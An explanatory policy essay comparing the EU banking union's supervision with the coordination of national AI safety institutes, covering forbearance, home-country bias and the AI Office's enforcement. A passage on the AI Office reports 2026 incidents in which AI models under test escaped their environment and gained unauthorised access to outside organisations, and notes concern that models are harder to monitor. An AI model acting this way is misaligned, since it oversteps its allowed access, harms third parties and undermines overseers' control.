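# What Europe's Banking Union Teaches about Coordinating National AI Safety Institutes

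## Who supervises banks and who examines AI developers

In the European banking union, euro area countries supervise their largest banks together and deal with failing ones through a common authority. It dates from November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over the supervision of about 120 large banks from national authorities. Until then, each country had supervised its own banks, even those that did much of their business abroad.

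AI safety institutes, which are about a decade younger than Europe's banking union, are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up something similar. Each institute answers to its own government, but people in other countries can use the models as soon as their developers put them online. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), called the risks "inherently transnational" and said that "no country can address them alone". European governments reached much the same view about their banks only after a financial crisis had cost them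 hundreds of billions of euros.

### Regulation, supervision and evaluation

Regulation means making rules that firms must follow. Supervision means continually examining particular firms, with powers to make them correct the problems examiners find. Evaluation is narrower. An evaluator measures a property of a product or a firm and reports the result, and others decide what to do next.

UniCredit, a large bank based in Milan, is subject to regulation, supervision and evaluation. The regulation comes from EU legislators, who require every bank, whether UniCredit or a savings bank in Finland, to have capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Supervision is specific to UniCredit. A joint team of ECB and national staff reads the bank's internal risk reports, questions its managers and goes through loan files, and once a year the ECB decides how much capital the bank must have on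 top of the minimum. A stress test is an evaluation. It estimates how much capital UniCredit would lose in an imagined recession, but the estimate doesn't oblige anyone to do anything until a supervisor acts on it.

These terms apply less evenly to an AI developer such as Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. It faces some regulation, since the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It also undergoes a fair amount of evaluation, for example when the British institute tests a new model before release and tells the company what it found. But hardly anyone monitors the company continuously with the power to make it change course.

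### What a bank supervisor does

A bank's capital is the funding it never has to pay back, mainly shareholders' money and the profits it has kept. Suppose a bank has lent out €100 million, with €92 million from depositors and €8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the bank owes its depositors €92 million but has only €90 million to pay them. Depositors who suspect this have good reason to withdraw their money before others do. Such a run can ruin even a sound bank, because it must sell its loans quickly at a discount. Banks also lend to one another, so the losses spread to other banks.

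Bank shareholders left to themselves tend to choose too little capital, because they collect the gains from lending more and cannot lose more than they put in. Depositors or the state bear much of the remaining loss.

The required amount depends on how risky the loans are. Each kind of loan has a risk weight, the percentage of it that counts in the calculation, and the minimum is

required capital = 8% × (the sum, over all loans, of risk weight × amount lent).

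With a risk weight of 35%, a mortgage of €100,000 counts as €35,000 and needs €2,800 of capital. A loan to a company of the same amount, with a risk weight of 100%, needs €8,000.

The figures in the formula are largely estimates, and many of them come from the bank. Large banks may calculate risk weights with their own statistical models if the supervisor approves. The value of a loan is also partly a matter of judgment. When a property developer has missed three payments, the bank may expect a recovery and keep the loan in its accounts at nearly full value, or it may write off half and show a loss. Both can be defensible, but the bank would prefer not to show a loss. This is the main reason why rules alone are not enough and someone has to inspect the bank.

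The ECB has wide powers to supervise banks. It can demand documents, send inspectors into a bank's offices, require more capital, restrict dividends, limit risky lines of business, remove directors, impose fines of up to a tenth of annual turnover and, as a last resort, withdraw a bank's licence. Supervisors rarely use the harsher powers. When they write to a bank asking for better controls, the bank usually responds because it knows that harsher measures could follow.

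### Home and host supervisors

UniCredit also owns HypoVereinsbank, a large German bank in Munich. Before 2014, the Bank of Italy was UniCredit's home supervisor, the authority of the country where a bank has its headquarters, and was responsible for the whole group. The German authorities were host supervisors, the authorities of a country where the bank also operates.

A host country's authority over a foreign bank's business depends on whether that business is a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary such as HypoVereinsbank is a separate company with its own capital and a licence from the host country, which supervises it. A branch is an office of the foreign bank. Under European rules, a bank licensed in one member country may open branches in all the others, and its home supervisor keeps most of the responsibility for them.

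Icesave is the standard example of how badly this can turn out for a host country. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki used that name to take online savings deposits from people in Britain and the Netherlands through its branches. (Iceland is outside the EU but follows its banking rules.) Iceland's supervisor was chiefly responsible for those branches and had the best view of the bank, but it answered to a country where few of the Icesave savers lived. When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit guarantee fund was far too small to pay them. The British and Dutch governments compensated their own savers and then spent years trying to recover the money from Iceland.

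### The parts of banking union

Heads of government backed the plan at a summit in June 2012. It eventually had three parts, and Europe has built two of them.

Common supervision started first, through the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). The ECB directly supervises the "significant" banks, mostly those with assets above €30 billion or special importance to their own country's economy. National supervisors still oversee roughly 2,000 smaller banks, under the ECB's general oversight. The change gave one authority the final say over both UniCredit's parent bank in Italy and its subsidiary in Germany.

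Common resolution followed in 2015. In a resolution, an authority takes a bank that is about to fail and sells it, splits it or makes its investors absorb the losses, so that payments and deposits continue. A Single Resolution Board in Brussels decides this for large banks and can draw on a fund that the banks have paid for. In June 2017, when the ECB concluded that Banco Popular of Spain was failing, the Board sold it overnight to its rival Santander for one euro. No depositors lost money, though shareholders and holders of the bank's riskiest debt lost their entire investment.

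The banking union still lacks common deposit insurance. The European Commission proposed it in November 2015, but governments have never agreed on it, so each country's scheme still guarantees its depositors up to €100,000. Because part of the cost of a bank failure still falls on individual countries even though supervision is European, governments have kept a direct interest in where a banking group holds its money.

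Banking rules were already largely the same across the EU before banking union, which mainly changed who applied them. The AI institutes have no common rulebook to start from.

### The AI institutes and their Network

The institutes have their own international body. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) presented the new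 name as a "re-focus" on the science of measuring AI and announced that Britain would coordinate the group.

The word "safety" was dropped, and the work since then has been about evaluation methods. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They did not agree on how much evaluators should disclose when the details could help someone misuse a model. A first joint guidance document followed at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for outside evaluators on topics such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable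 and getting a model's best performance. This work is useful, and some of it is hard, but it does not establish what a developer must do after a bad result.

The Network's members also still pursue their national interests. The American institute belongs to NIST, the US standards agency, which wrote in its account of the Network's work that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions (NIST, 2026).

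### What the institutes can and cannot do

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation with more than 100 technical staff and, by its own account, "priority access to top models". Since July 2026 it has belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. It moved there when the prime minister broke up its former ministry and spread the ministry's functions over several others, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Narayan describes the institute's job as understanding what advanced systems can do, working with developers to strengthen security before release, and supplying the government with independent evidence. It seems to do this well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models that were not yet public.

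It has no legal power to require any of this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate voluntarily, and in the committee's view nothing ensures that they will let the institute see a model before launch, report incidents, or respond when they and the government disagree about a model. The committee lists the powers to demand access and to halt a release among those Britain lacks.

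The weakness had shown two months earlier, in September, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". In the same announcement, the AI minister told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", whereas a bank supervisor with the same worry could have issued an order.

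The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and assesses the systems of "adversary" countries. It is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a duty the Department of Commerce had given it in the same words under its previous name. This is an odd duty for an examiner, because a bank supervisor whose written remit included protecting its country's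 banks from foreign rules would have trouble persuading host supervisors that its reports were neutral.

The center is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, had described a plan to move three senior officials there outright. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to suit the industry, while others expect the center to gain influence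 and perhaps money. NIST lists an item on a Chinese model from August 2026 and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the case when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Washington can compel developers, but those powers lie outside the center. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily show certain models to the government for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. The government completed its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it had not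 released the text. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that ten days after the executive order, the commerce secretary used export-control law to direct Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its newest models. The company suspended them for all customers. Export control can compel a developer to restrict who has a technology, but it gives nobody a continuing view of how the developer manages its risks.

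The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, comes closest to a supervisor. RUSI notes that it can demand information and documents, evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to evaluate them, all on a published legal basis. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider or restrict a model's sale in the EU. But RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. If that is right, the British institute may have gained some of its early access because it cannot punish anyone, and a government that gave its institute the power to punish could find that developers voluntarily showed it less. Banks are no more eager to be supervised, but they cannot operate without a licence.

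Two of the Network's smaller members show how modest an institute can be. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), set up in early 2025, is a partnership of four existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. It contributed advice to the Network's 2026 papers on what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise are all limited. Singapore's institute, part of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, contributed work on testing whole AI systems as people use them. For products already on sale, this testing doesn't require access to unreleased models.

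| Body | Legal powers over developers | Access to models | Staff or money | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Voluntary, often before release; interrupted for 17 days in 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Cabinet Office |
| US center (CAISI, now CAISSI) | None of its own | Voluntary agreements | $10 million a year | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine and restrict sales | By law, though developers are reluctant | More than 140 posts planned at its launch in 2024 | European Commission |
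| France (INESIA) | None; the AI Act leaves general-purpose models to the Commission | By agreement | People from four existing public bodies | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat; economy ministry |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | None | By agreement | Part of a university research centre | Nanyang Technological University, with government funding |

### How far the comparison reaches

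Apart from the AI Office, these bodies are evaluators. They resemble supervisors in that they examine particular firms, see confidential material and try to get problems fixed before harm is done. But they lack a supervisor's powers and have a more limited view of the firm. An ECB team follows a bank from year to year, whereas an institute may see one model for a few weeks, at the developer's invitation.

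The distinction between home and host supervisors carries over better. The most advanced developers are mostly American or Chinese, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, and so beyond the reach of British law. The United States is therefore a home country in roughly the banking sense, and most other members of the Network are hosts. China is also a home country but does not belong to the Network. The hosts are in a weaker position than Germany was with UniCredit, because HypoVereinsbank needed a German licence, whereas a model arrives over the internet. Only the EU has made entry to its market depend on rules it can enforce itself. The others see a new model early only if the developer agrees and, as Britain learned in September, the developer's own government does not object.

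National bank supervisors put off dealing with known problems, favoured their own country's banks, and withheld information that other supervisors needed. Governments tried remedies ranging from standing groups in which supervisors exchanged information, to peer reviews of an authority's work, to joint teams under a central authority. AI safety institutes mostly test and advise, and most have no powers to pool. Which of these failures could recur among them, and which of the remedies could they use?

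## Supervisory forbearance

A supervisor forbears when it has a power, knows that a bank meets the conditions for its use, and does not use it. Outsiders can look up what powers a supervisor has, but the evidence of what it knew sits in confidential files. (Bankers also use the word for the easier terms they give a borrower who cannot pay, which is a different matter.)

Suppose a bank must have capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. It reports 8%, but the supervisor's examiners have read the loan files and concluded that the true figure is 6%. Below 8%, the law lets the supervisor stop the bank from paying dividends. The supervisor is forbearing if it lets the bank keep paying them and demands nothing else.

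With small changes, the story would no longer be one of forbearance. If the examiners never opened the files, the supervisor is ignorant, perhaps culpably so, and needs more or better examiners. If the law gives the supervisor no authority over dividends, only legislators can fix that. If parliament has postponed the 8% requirement until next year, the bank is not in breach. EU legislators made that kind of choice in 2026 when they postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. Such a delay may be unwise, but legislators decide on it publicly, and voters know who is responsible.

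Lawful discretion is harder to separate from forbearance. Supervisors can normally choose among several measures, so a supervisor that allows the dividend but orders the bank to raise new capital within six months has used its powers. If the bank raises none and the supervisor keeps extending the deadline, the supervisor is forbearing. Most banking law leaves the boundary vague, but in 1991 the United States defined it for the worst cases. When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, its supervisor must normally place it in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, however good the bank's prospects look.

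A supervisor may forbear because it has been captured, meaning that it has come to serve the firms it supervises. But it may also forbear out of honest concern for local borrowers, or out of embarrassment. And a captured supervisor can favour its banks in other ways, such as by approving models that produce misleadingly low risk weights.

### Why supervisors wait

Return to the bank that owes its depositors €92 million, and whose loans have fallen in value from €100 million to €90 million. Closing it today costs the deposit insurer €2 million. If the supervisor waits a year, there is an even chance that the loans will recover to €95 million, in which case the insurer pays nothing, and an even chance that they will fall to €80 million, in which case it pays €12 million. The average cost of waiting is

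½ × €0 + ½ × €12 million = €6 million,

three times the cost of closing the bank now. Yet half the time, the supervisor who waited will look wise. The shareholders want to wait too, because closure leaves them with nothing and a recovery leaves them with €3 million. They may even want the bank to make riskier loans in the meantime, since the insurer would bear most of any further loss.

A supervisor that announces a loss today has to explain why it reported none last year. The explanation becomes more awkward with each year of delay, so each delay gives the supervisor a stronger reason to wait again.

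Making a bank rebuild its capital can also hurt the local economy. The bank may lend less and call in loans to shaky firms, and employers and politicians will complain within weeks. The cost of waiting comes later, perhaps under the supervisor's successor, and falls on taxpayers and the other banks that pay for deposit insurance. If the bank operates across borders, people abroad bear part of it.

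Forbearance is sometimes right, because in a panic loans sell for much less than borrowers will eventually repay. A supervisor that closed every bank that looked insolvent on one bad day would destroy some sound ones. This makes forbearance easy to defend at the time. American regulators could defend it in the early 1980s, when high interest rates had made many savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, insolvent. The regulators let them stay open, partly because they hoped for a recovery and partly because the deposit insurer did not have the money to close them. Many then grew quickly by making risky property loans. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later put the cost to taxpayers at about $124 billion.

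### American examiners who take turns

Forbearance is difficult to measure because a bank with a lenient supervisor and a bank with no problems can have the same clean record. The ideal test would have two supervisors examine the same bank separately, and American law comes close to this. A bank with a state charter has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two have generally alternated examinations, which take place every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

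*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners from 1996 to 2010. Banks cannot choose whose turn it is to examine them, and there is no reason they should regularly be in worse health in the years when federal examiners come. Simply comparing banks under different supervisors would be misleading, because banks choose their charters and some choose the supervisor they expect to be more lenient.

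Each examination ends in a rating from 1, the best, to 5, based on separate scores for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise the price of a bank's deposit insurance. Only banks with a rating of 1 or 2 take part in the rotation, so the study is mainly about the point at which an examiner first records a problem. Most of the banks were small, with average assets between $95 million and $160 million in 1996.

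Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, a ratio of about 1.6 to one, which the paper describes as almost twice as often. The federal share was 73% where the federal partner was the Federal Reserve and 60% where it was the FDIC. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the management score, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

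Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios while a federal supervisor was in charge, though their lending grew no more slowly. Some of the changes in bad loans and profits began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. If banks were adjusting their accounts in anticipation of a stricter examination, the real difference between the examiners is larger than the measured one.

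A tougher rating is not necessarily more accurate, so the paper also looks at what happened to the banks. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of the government aid they received in the financial crisis, and where the FDIC had sold troubled banks' assets at deeper discounts. The evidence on individual banks is more persuasive. A bank was 40% more likely to end up with a rating of 4 or 5 if its past federal ratings had been harsher than its state ratings by one standard deviation more. This held after accounting for the bank's earlier ratings and for the possibility that examiners disagree more about complicated banks.

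They also studied the introduction of the rotation. Before it, both supervisors had overseen each bank in every period. Once the supervisors began to alternate, banks saw the tougher one half as often and were treated more leniently. Their ratings improved and their reported bad loans fell, compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed.

As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the link between lenient ratings and failures need not be causal. A local recession could ruin banks and make examiners more lenient at the same time. Recession does seem to explain much of the leniency, since local unemployment accounted for more of it than any other cause they tested. State supervisors apparently worried about what strictness would do to the local economy. Supervisors with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption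 as a cause, including the "revolving door" through which supervisors take jobs in the industry.

An examiner who spares a bank because the town has lost its main employer knows that the bank has a problem, so leniency out of concern for the local economy fits the definition of forbearance well. The definition fits poorly when skilled staff are scarce, because an overworked examiner may miss the problem. Since these cases can't be told apart from the ratings, the study measures leniency as a whole, of which forbearance is an unknown, though probably substantial, part.

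The state supervisors' professional association objected to the January 2012 draft in a letter to the economists (CSBS 2012). It complained that they had not contacted any state regulator and did not understand how examinations work. It wrote that state and federal examiners share their conclusions whoever leads the examination, and that staff from both often attend meetings with a bank's management, especially when a downgrade is likely. In joint examinations they agree on the rating together, so the association saw no sense in crediting it to the lead agency. This account may well be accurate, but it weakens the result only slightly, because consultation should narrow the gap between state and federal ratings, and the gap was large anyway. The gap also remained when the economists excluded the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where joint examinations are usual.

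CSBS argued more convincingly that the harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. Examiners can get a problem fixed without a downgrade, and a state official may know things about the local economy that a federal one does not. The association also called the draft's suggestion of capture insulting and unsupported, and the 2013 version's finding on corruption partly supports that objection.

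The letter also described leniency by a federal supervisor. In November 2008 the FDIC's board met to discuss emergency help for Citigroup, one of the largest American banks. Citigroup's federal supervisor was close to having to shut the company's national banks for lack of cash, but still rated its liquidity 3, the middle of the scale. Asked why, the head of the agency replied that the rating essentially anticipated the effect of the rescue. So federal examiners could be more lenient with a bank too large to close than with a small-town bank. This is a worrying precedent for AI, where the most advanced developers are few and very large.

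### What the ECB found in 2014

The ECB had one opportunity to check national supervisors' work on a large scale. Before it took over supervision in November 2014, it reviewed 130 banks with combined assets of about €22 trillion. National supervisors' staff and private auditors carried out most of the review, using the ECB's method. They checked the files of some 119,000 borrowers and revalued about 170,000 pieces of collateral. A stress test then estimated how the banks would fare in a recession.

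According to the results the ECB published that October, the banks had overvalued their assets by €47.5 billion at the end of 2013. Italian banks accounted for €12 billion of this, Greek banks for €7.6 billion and German banks for €6.7 billion. The reviewers also added €136 billion to the €743 billion of loans that the banks already classed as non-performing, broadly those more than 90 days overdue or unlikely to be repaid in full. After the stress test, 25 banks were short of capital by a total of €24.6 billion. Twelve of them had already raised enough during 2014, so the other 13 still had to raise €9.5 billion.

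| Country | Banks short of capital | Total shortfall (€ billion) | Still missing after capital raised in 2014 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Greece | 3 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Cyprus | 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Portugal | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Austria | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ireland | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Belgium | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Germany | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Slovenia | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
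| Spain | 1 | under 0.1 | 0 |

The write-downs are a better measure of the overvaluation that national supervisors had tolerated than the shortfalls, which also depend on the losses in a hypothetical recession and on how much capital each bank started with. German banks had to write down almost as much as Greek ones, but nearly all of them could absorb it. Across all 130 banks, the write-downs came to only about 0.2% of assets, though in Greece they were concentrated in four banks.

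Neither measure shows that a national supervisor knew the values were wrong. Countries had used different definitions of a non-performing loan, and about two-fifths of the €136 billion came from applying the same definition to every bank. Reviewers found much of the rest because they opened far more files than a supervisor ordinarily would. Greece and Italy had also been through deep recessions, which would have left bad loans even under the strictest supervision. Spain's shortfall was small partly because of an earlier clean-up, in which outside consultants reviewed its banks in 2012 as part of a European rescue.

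The figures could also understate past leniency. The banks had a year's notice, and many wrote down loans and raised capital before the reviewers arrived, much as American banks did before a federal examination. The ECB also had mixed motives. It stood to gain from exposing old losses before it could be blamed for them, but Europe did not yet have a common fund for failing banks, and revealing a very large capital shortfall could have started a panic. Proving forbearance would require evidence the review did not publish, such as a memo showing that a national examiner had identified a loss before the supervisor decided not to act on it.

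### Institutes that depend on an invitation

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute tests an unreleased model, finds that its safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon are easy to defeat, and softens its report so that the company will let it test the next model. This is not forbearance, because forbearance means not using a power, and the institute has no power to stop a release. Softening the report may still do as much harm, since an accurate report is the main thing the institute has to offer.

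The leniency would come from dependence on voluntary access. Much of an institute's value to its government lies in seeing models early, which it can do only if developers agree. Even if developers threaten nothing, staff can infer that a harsh report in March might mean later or shorter access in June. Nobody has linked the British institute's 17 days without new American models to its findings, but the episode showed how suddenly access can end. Bank supervisors do not have this worry, because banks need a licence to operate.

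No case of such softening has become public. It would be hard to spot, because an institute can soften its findings without writing anything false. It can report a serious weakness privately and leave it out of the published summary, or spend its few weeks of testing on questions that are unlikely to embarrass anyone. But its staff have reasons to resist, because their standing among other researchers depends on finding problems, and another evaluator may test the same model and publish the results.

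The American rotation suggests a way to look for this leniency. If several institutes tested the same models separately, and those most dependent on a developer's goodwill regularly reported milder results, that would be a warning sign. It would be weaker evidence than the bank ratings, because a milder result might come from a weaker test. The American examiners shared a scale and a manual, while the institutes are still working out how to make their results comparable.

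A legal right of access would remove this motive. The EU's AI Office now has that right, but its real powers also give it other reasons to delay.

### The AI Office before and after August 2026

The AI Act's duties on providers of the most advanced models, including a duty to notify the Commission of them, applied from 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says that providers generally have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major companies seemed slow to disclose what they had trained their models on. The AI Office could not have punished a company at that point, even if it was certain that the company was breaking the law. Legislators had chosen this delay, so by the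 strict definition the Office could not have practised forbearance.

The Office spent that year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the new powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Those powers include ordering a provider to reduce a risk, and fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative". Bank supervisors also start with a conversation, which usually works. But officials who have spent a year building good relations may find it awkward to send the first formal demand.

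The Commission sent its security requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that it asked selected developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they act on the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor use after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the security requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Leaving those providers out is sensible if they had already answered the questions, but if the Commission spared them only because relations were good, it would be the start of the kind of leniency the American study measured.

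Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are a harder test. During testing, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model, also during testing, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

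By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

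After four months, the Office has publicly asked questions but has announced no fine and no order to change or withdraw a model. This is not yet forbearance, because the Commission is still establishing what happened, and lawyers disagree about whether it has the power to act. The AI Act exempts research, and both models were being tested. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If they are right and the replies show a breach, the Commission will know about the breach and have the power to act on it, and leaving it uncorrected would then be forbearance.

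Even then, forbearance might be difficult to prove. When a bank supervisor's examiners calculate a capital ratio of 6% and the law requires 8%, the supervisor has a record of the shortfall. But whether an AI developer has done enough to assess and reduce a risk is a matter of judgment, and a regulator that would rather not act can keep asking for information for a long time without admitting that it already knows the answer.

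The Commission has some of the same reasons to wait as a bank supervisor. A developer can promise that its next model, perhaps only months away, will be safer. Restricting the current one would immediately inconvenience European firms that use it, while the harm from leaving it alone is uncertain and may happen elsewhere. Staffing could also slow the AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect.

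Some people outside the Commission already want to limit its room for delay. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to check what developers report about themselves. Without it, the Office could miss violations and so never have to decide whether to act on them.

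## Home-country bias

A supervisor with a home-country bias gives the interests or firms of its own country more weight than the common rules allow. It may ignore losses abroad, protect national firms, or treat foreign firms more harshly than domestic ones in the same condition. Bias is hard to tell from ordinary loyalty, because EU law requires national supervisors to consider how their decisions affect financial stability in other member countries but does not specify how much weight those effects should get.

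Home-country bias and forbearance often occur together, but either can occur alone. A supervisor that delays closing a purely domestic bank because closure would expose the supervisor's own past mistakes is forbearing, but it isn't favoring its country over others. Stopping a sound foreign bank from buying a domestic one, only to keep it domestically owned, is bias without forbearance, because the supervisor is using its powers rather than neglecting them. The American state examiners fall between these cases. Their banks were local, but a national fund insured the deposits, so a state that spared a bank passed part of the risk on to the rest of the country.

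### Losses that fall abroad

Suppose a bank is in trouble, and closing it now would cost its home country €4 billion. If the supervisor waits, there is a 60% chance that the bank will recover at no cost to anyone and a 40% chance that it will fail and cause losses of €20 billion. The expected cost of waiting is

40% × €20 billion = €8 billion,

so a supervisor that counts every country's losses closes the bank. But suppose the bank does most of its business abroad, and only 40% of the losses would fall at home. A supervisor that counts only those puts the cost of waiting at 40% × €8 billion = €3.2 billion. That is less than €4 billion, so it waits. It need not be captured or incompetent to do this.

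The decision changes at the home share of the loss, *s*, that makes the two costs equal:

*s* × €8 billion = €4 billion, so *s* = 50%.

The national supervisor closes the bank, as it should, if more than half of the loss would fall at home, but waits if less than half would.

Banks usually weaken gradually, so in practice this bias would delay intervention. A supervisor that counts all €20 billion of losses acts once the chance of failure passes 20%, when the expected loss exceeds €4 billion. One that counts only the 40% of losses that fall at home, or €8 billion, waits until the chance of failure passes 50%.

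In the example, the home country bears the whole cost of closing the bank. If foreigners bore 60% of that cost too, the national supervisor would compare a €3.2 billion cost of waiting with a €1.6 billion cost of closing the bank, and would close it. So a bank's foreign business distorts the decision only when foreigners' share of the cost of waiting differs from their share of the cost of closing.

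### When supervisors stepped in

Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, turn this idea into a model and test it on the financial crisis. In their model, a bank invests 1 unit of money, which comes partly from depositors and partly from shareholders. With probability λ the investment succeeds and pays *R*. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the bank's failure costs the wider economy a further *c*. The supervisor learns λ along the way and can stop the bank and recover the original 1. Stopping and continuing are equally good when

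λ*R* − (1 − λ)*c* = 1, which gives λ = (1 + *c*) / (*R* + *c*).

With a return of 8.5% (*R* = 1.085) and *c* = 0.5, this comes to 0.946, so the supervisor should step in once the chance of failure exceeds 5.4%.

A national supervisor leaves foreigners out of the calculation, and the effect depends on who the foreigners are. Shareholders gain most from waiting, while depositors and the local economy share the loss if the bank fails. When the depositors or borrowers are foreign, the supervisor overlooks part of the cost of waiting and becomes too lenient. When the shareholders are foreign, it overlooks part of the gain and becomes too strict. Using the same numbers, and deposits worth 90% of the balance sheet, Beck and colleagues calculated when a national supervisor would step in:

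| Bank | Chance of failure at which the supervisor steps in |
|---|---|
| Entirely domestic | 5.4% |
| Half of its deposits are foreign | 7.5% |
| Half of its lending is foreign | 6.4% |
| Half of its shares are foreign | 2.8% |

If the three foreign shares are equal, the distortions cancel out and the supervisor steps in at 5.4% again, however international the bank is.

To test the model, Beck and colleagues collected data on 55 American and western European banks in which authorities intervened between 2007 and 2009. They measured each bank's health by the price of insuring its debt against default three days before the intervention. A high price means investors thought the bank was in serious trouble, and therefore that the authorities had waited a long time. The insurance cost 4.2% of the debt a year on average, and ranged from 0.5% to 36%.

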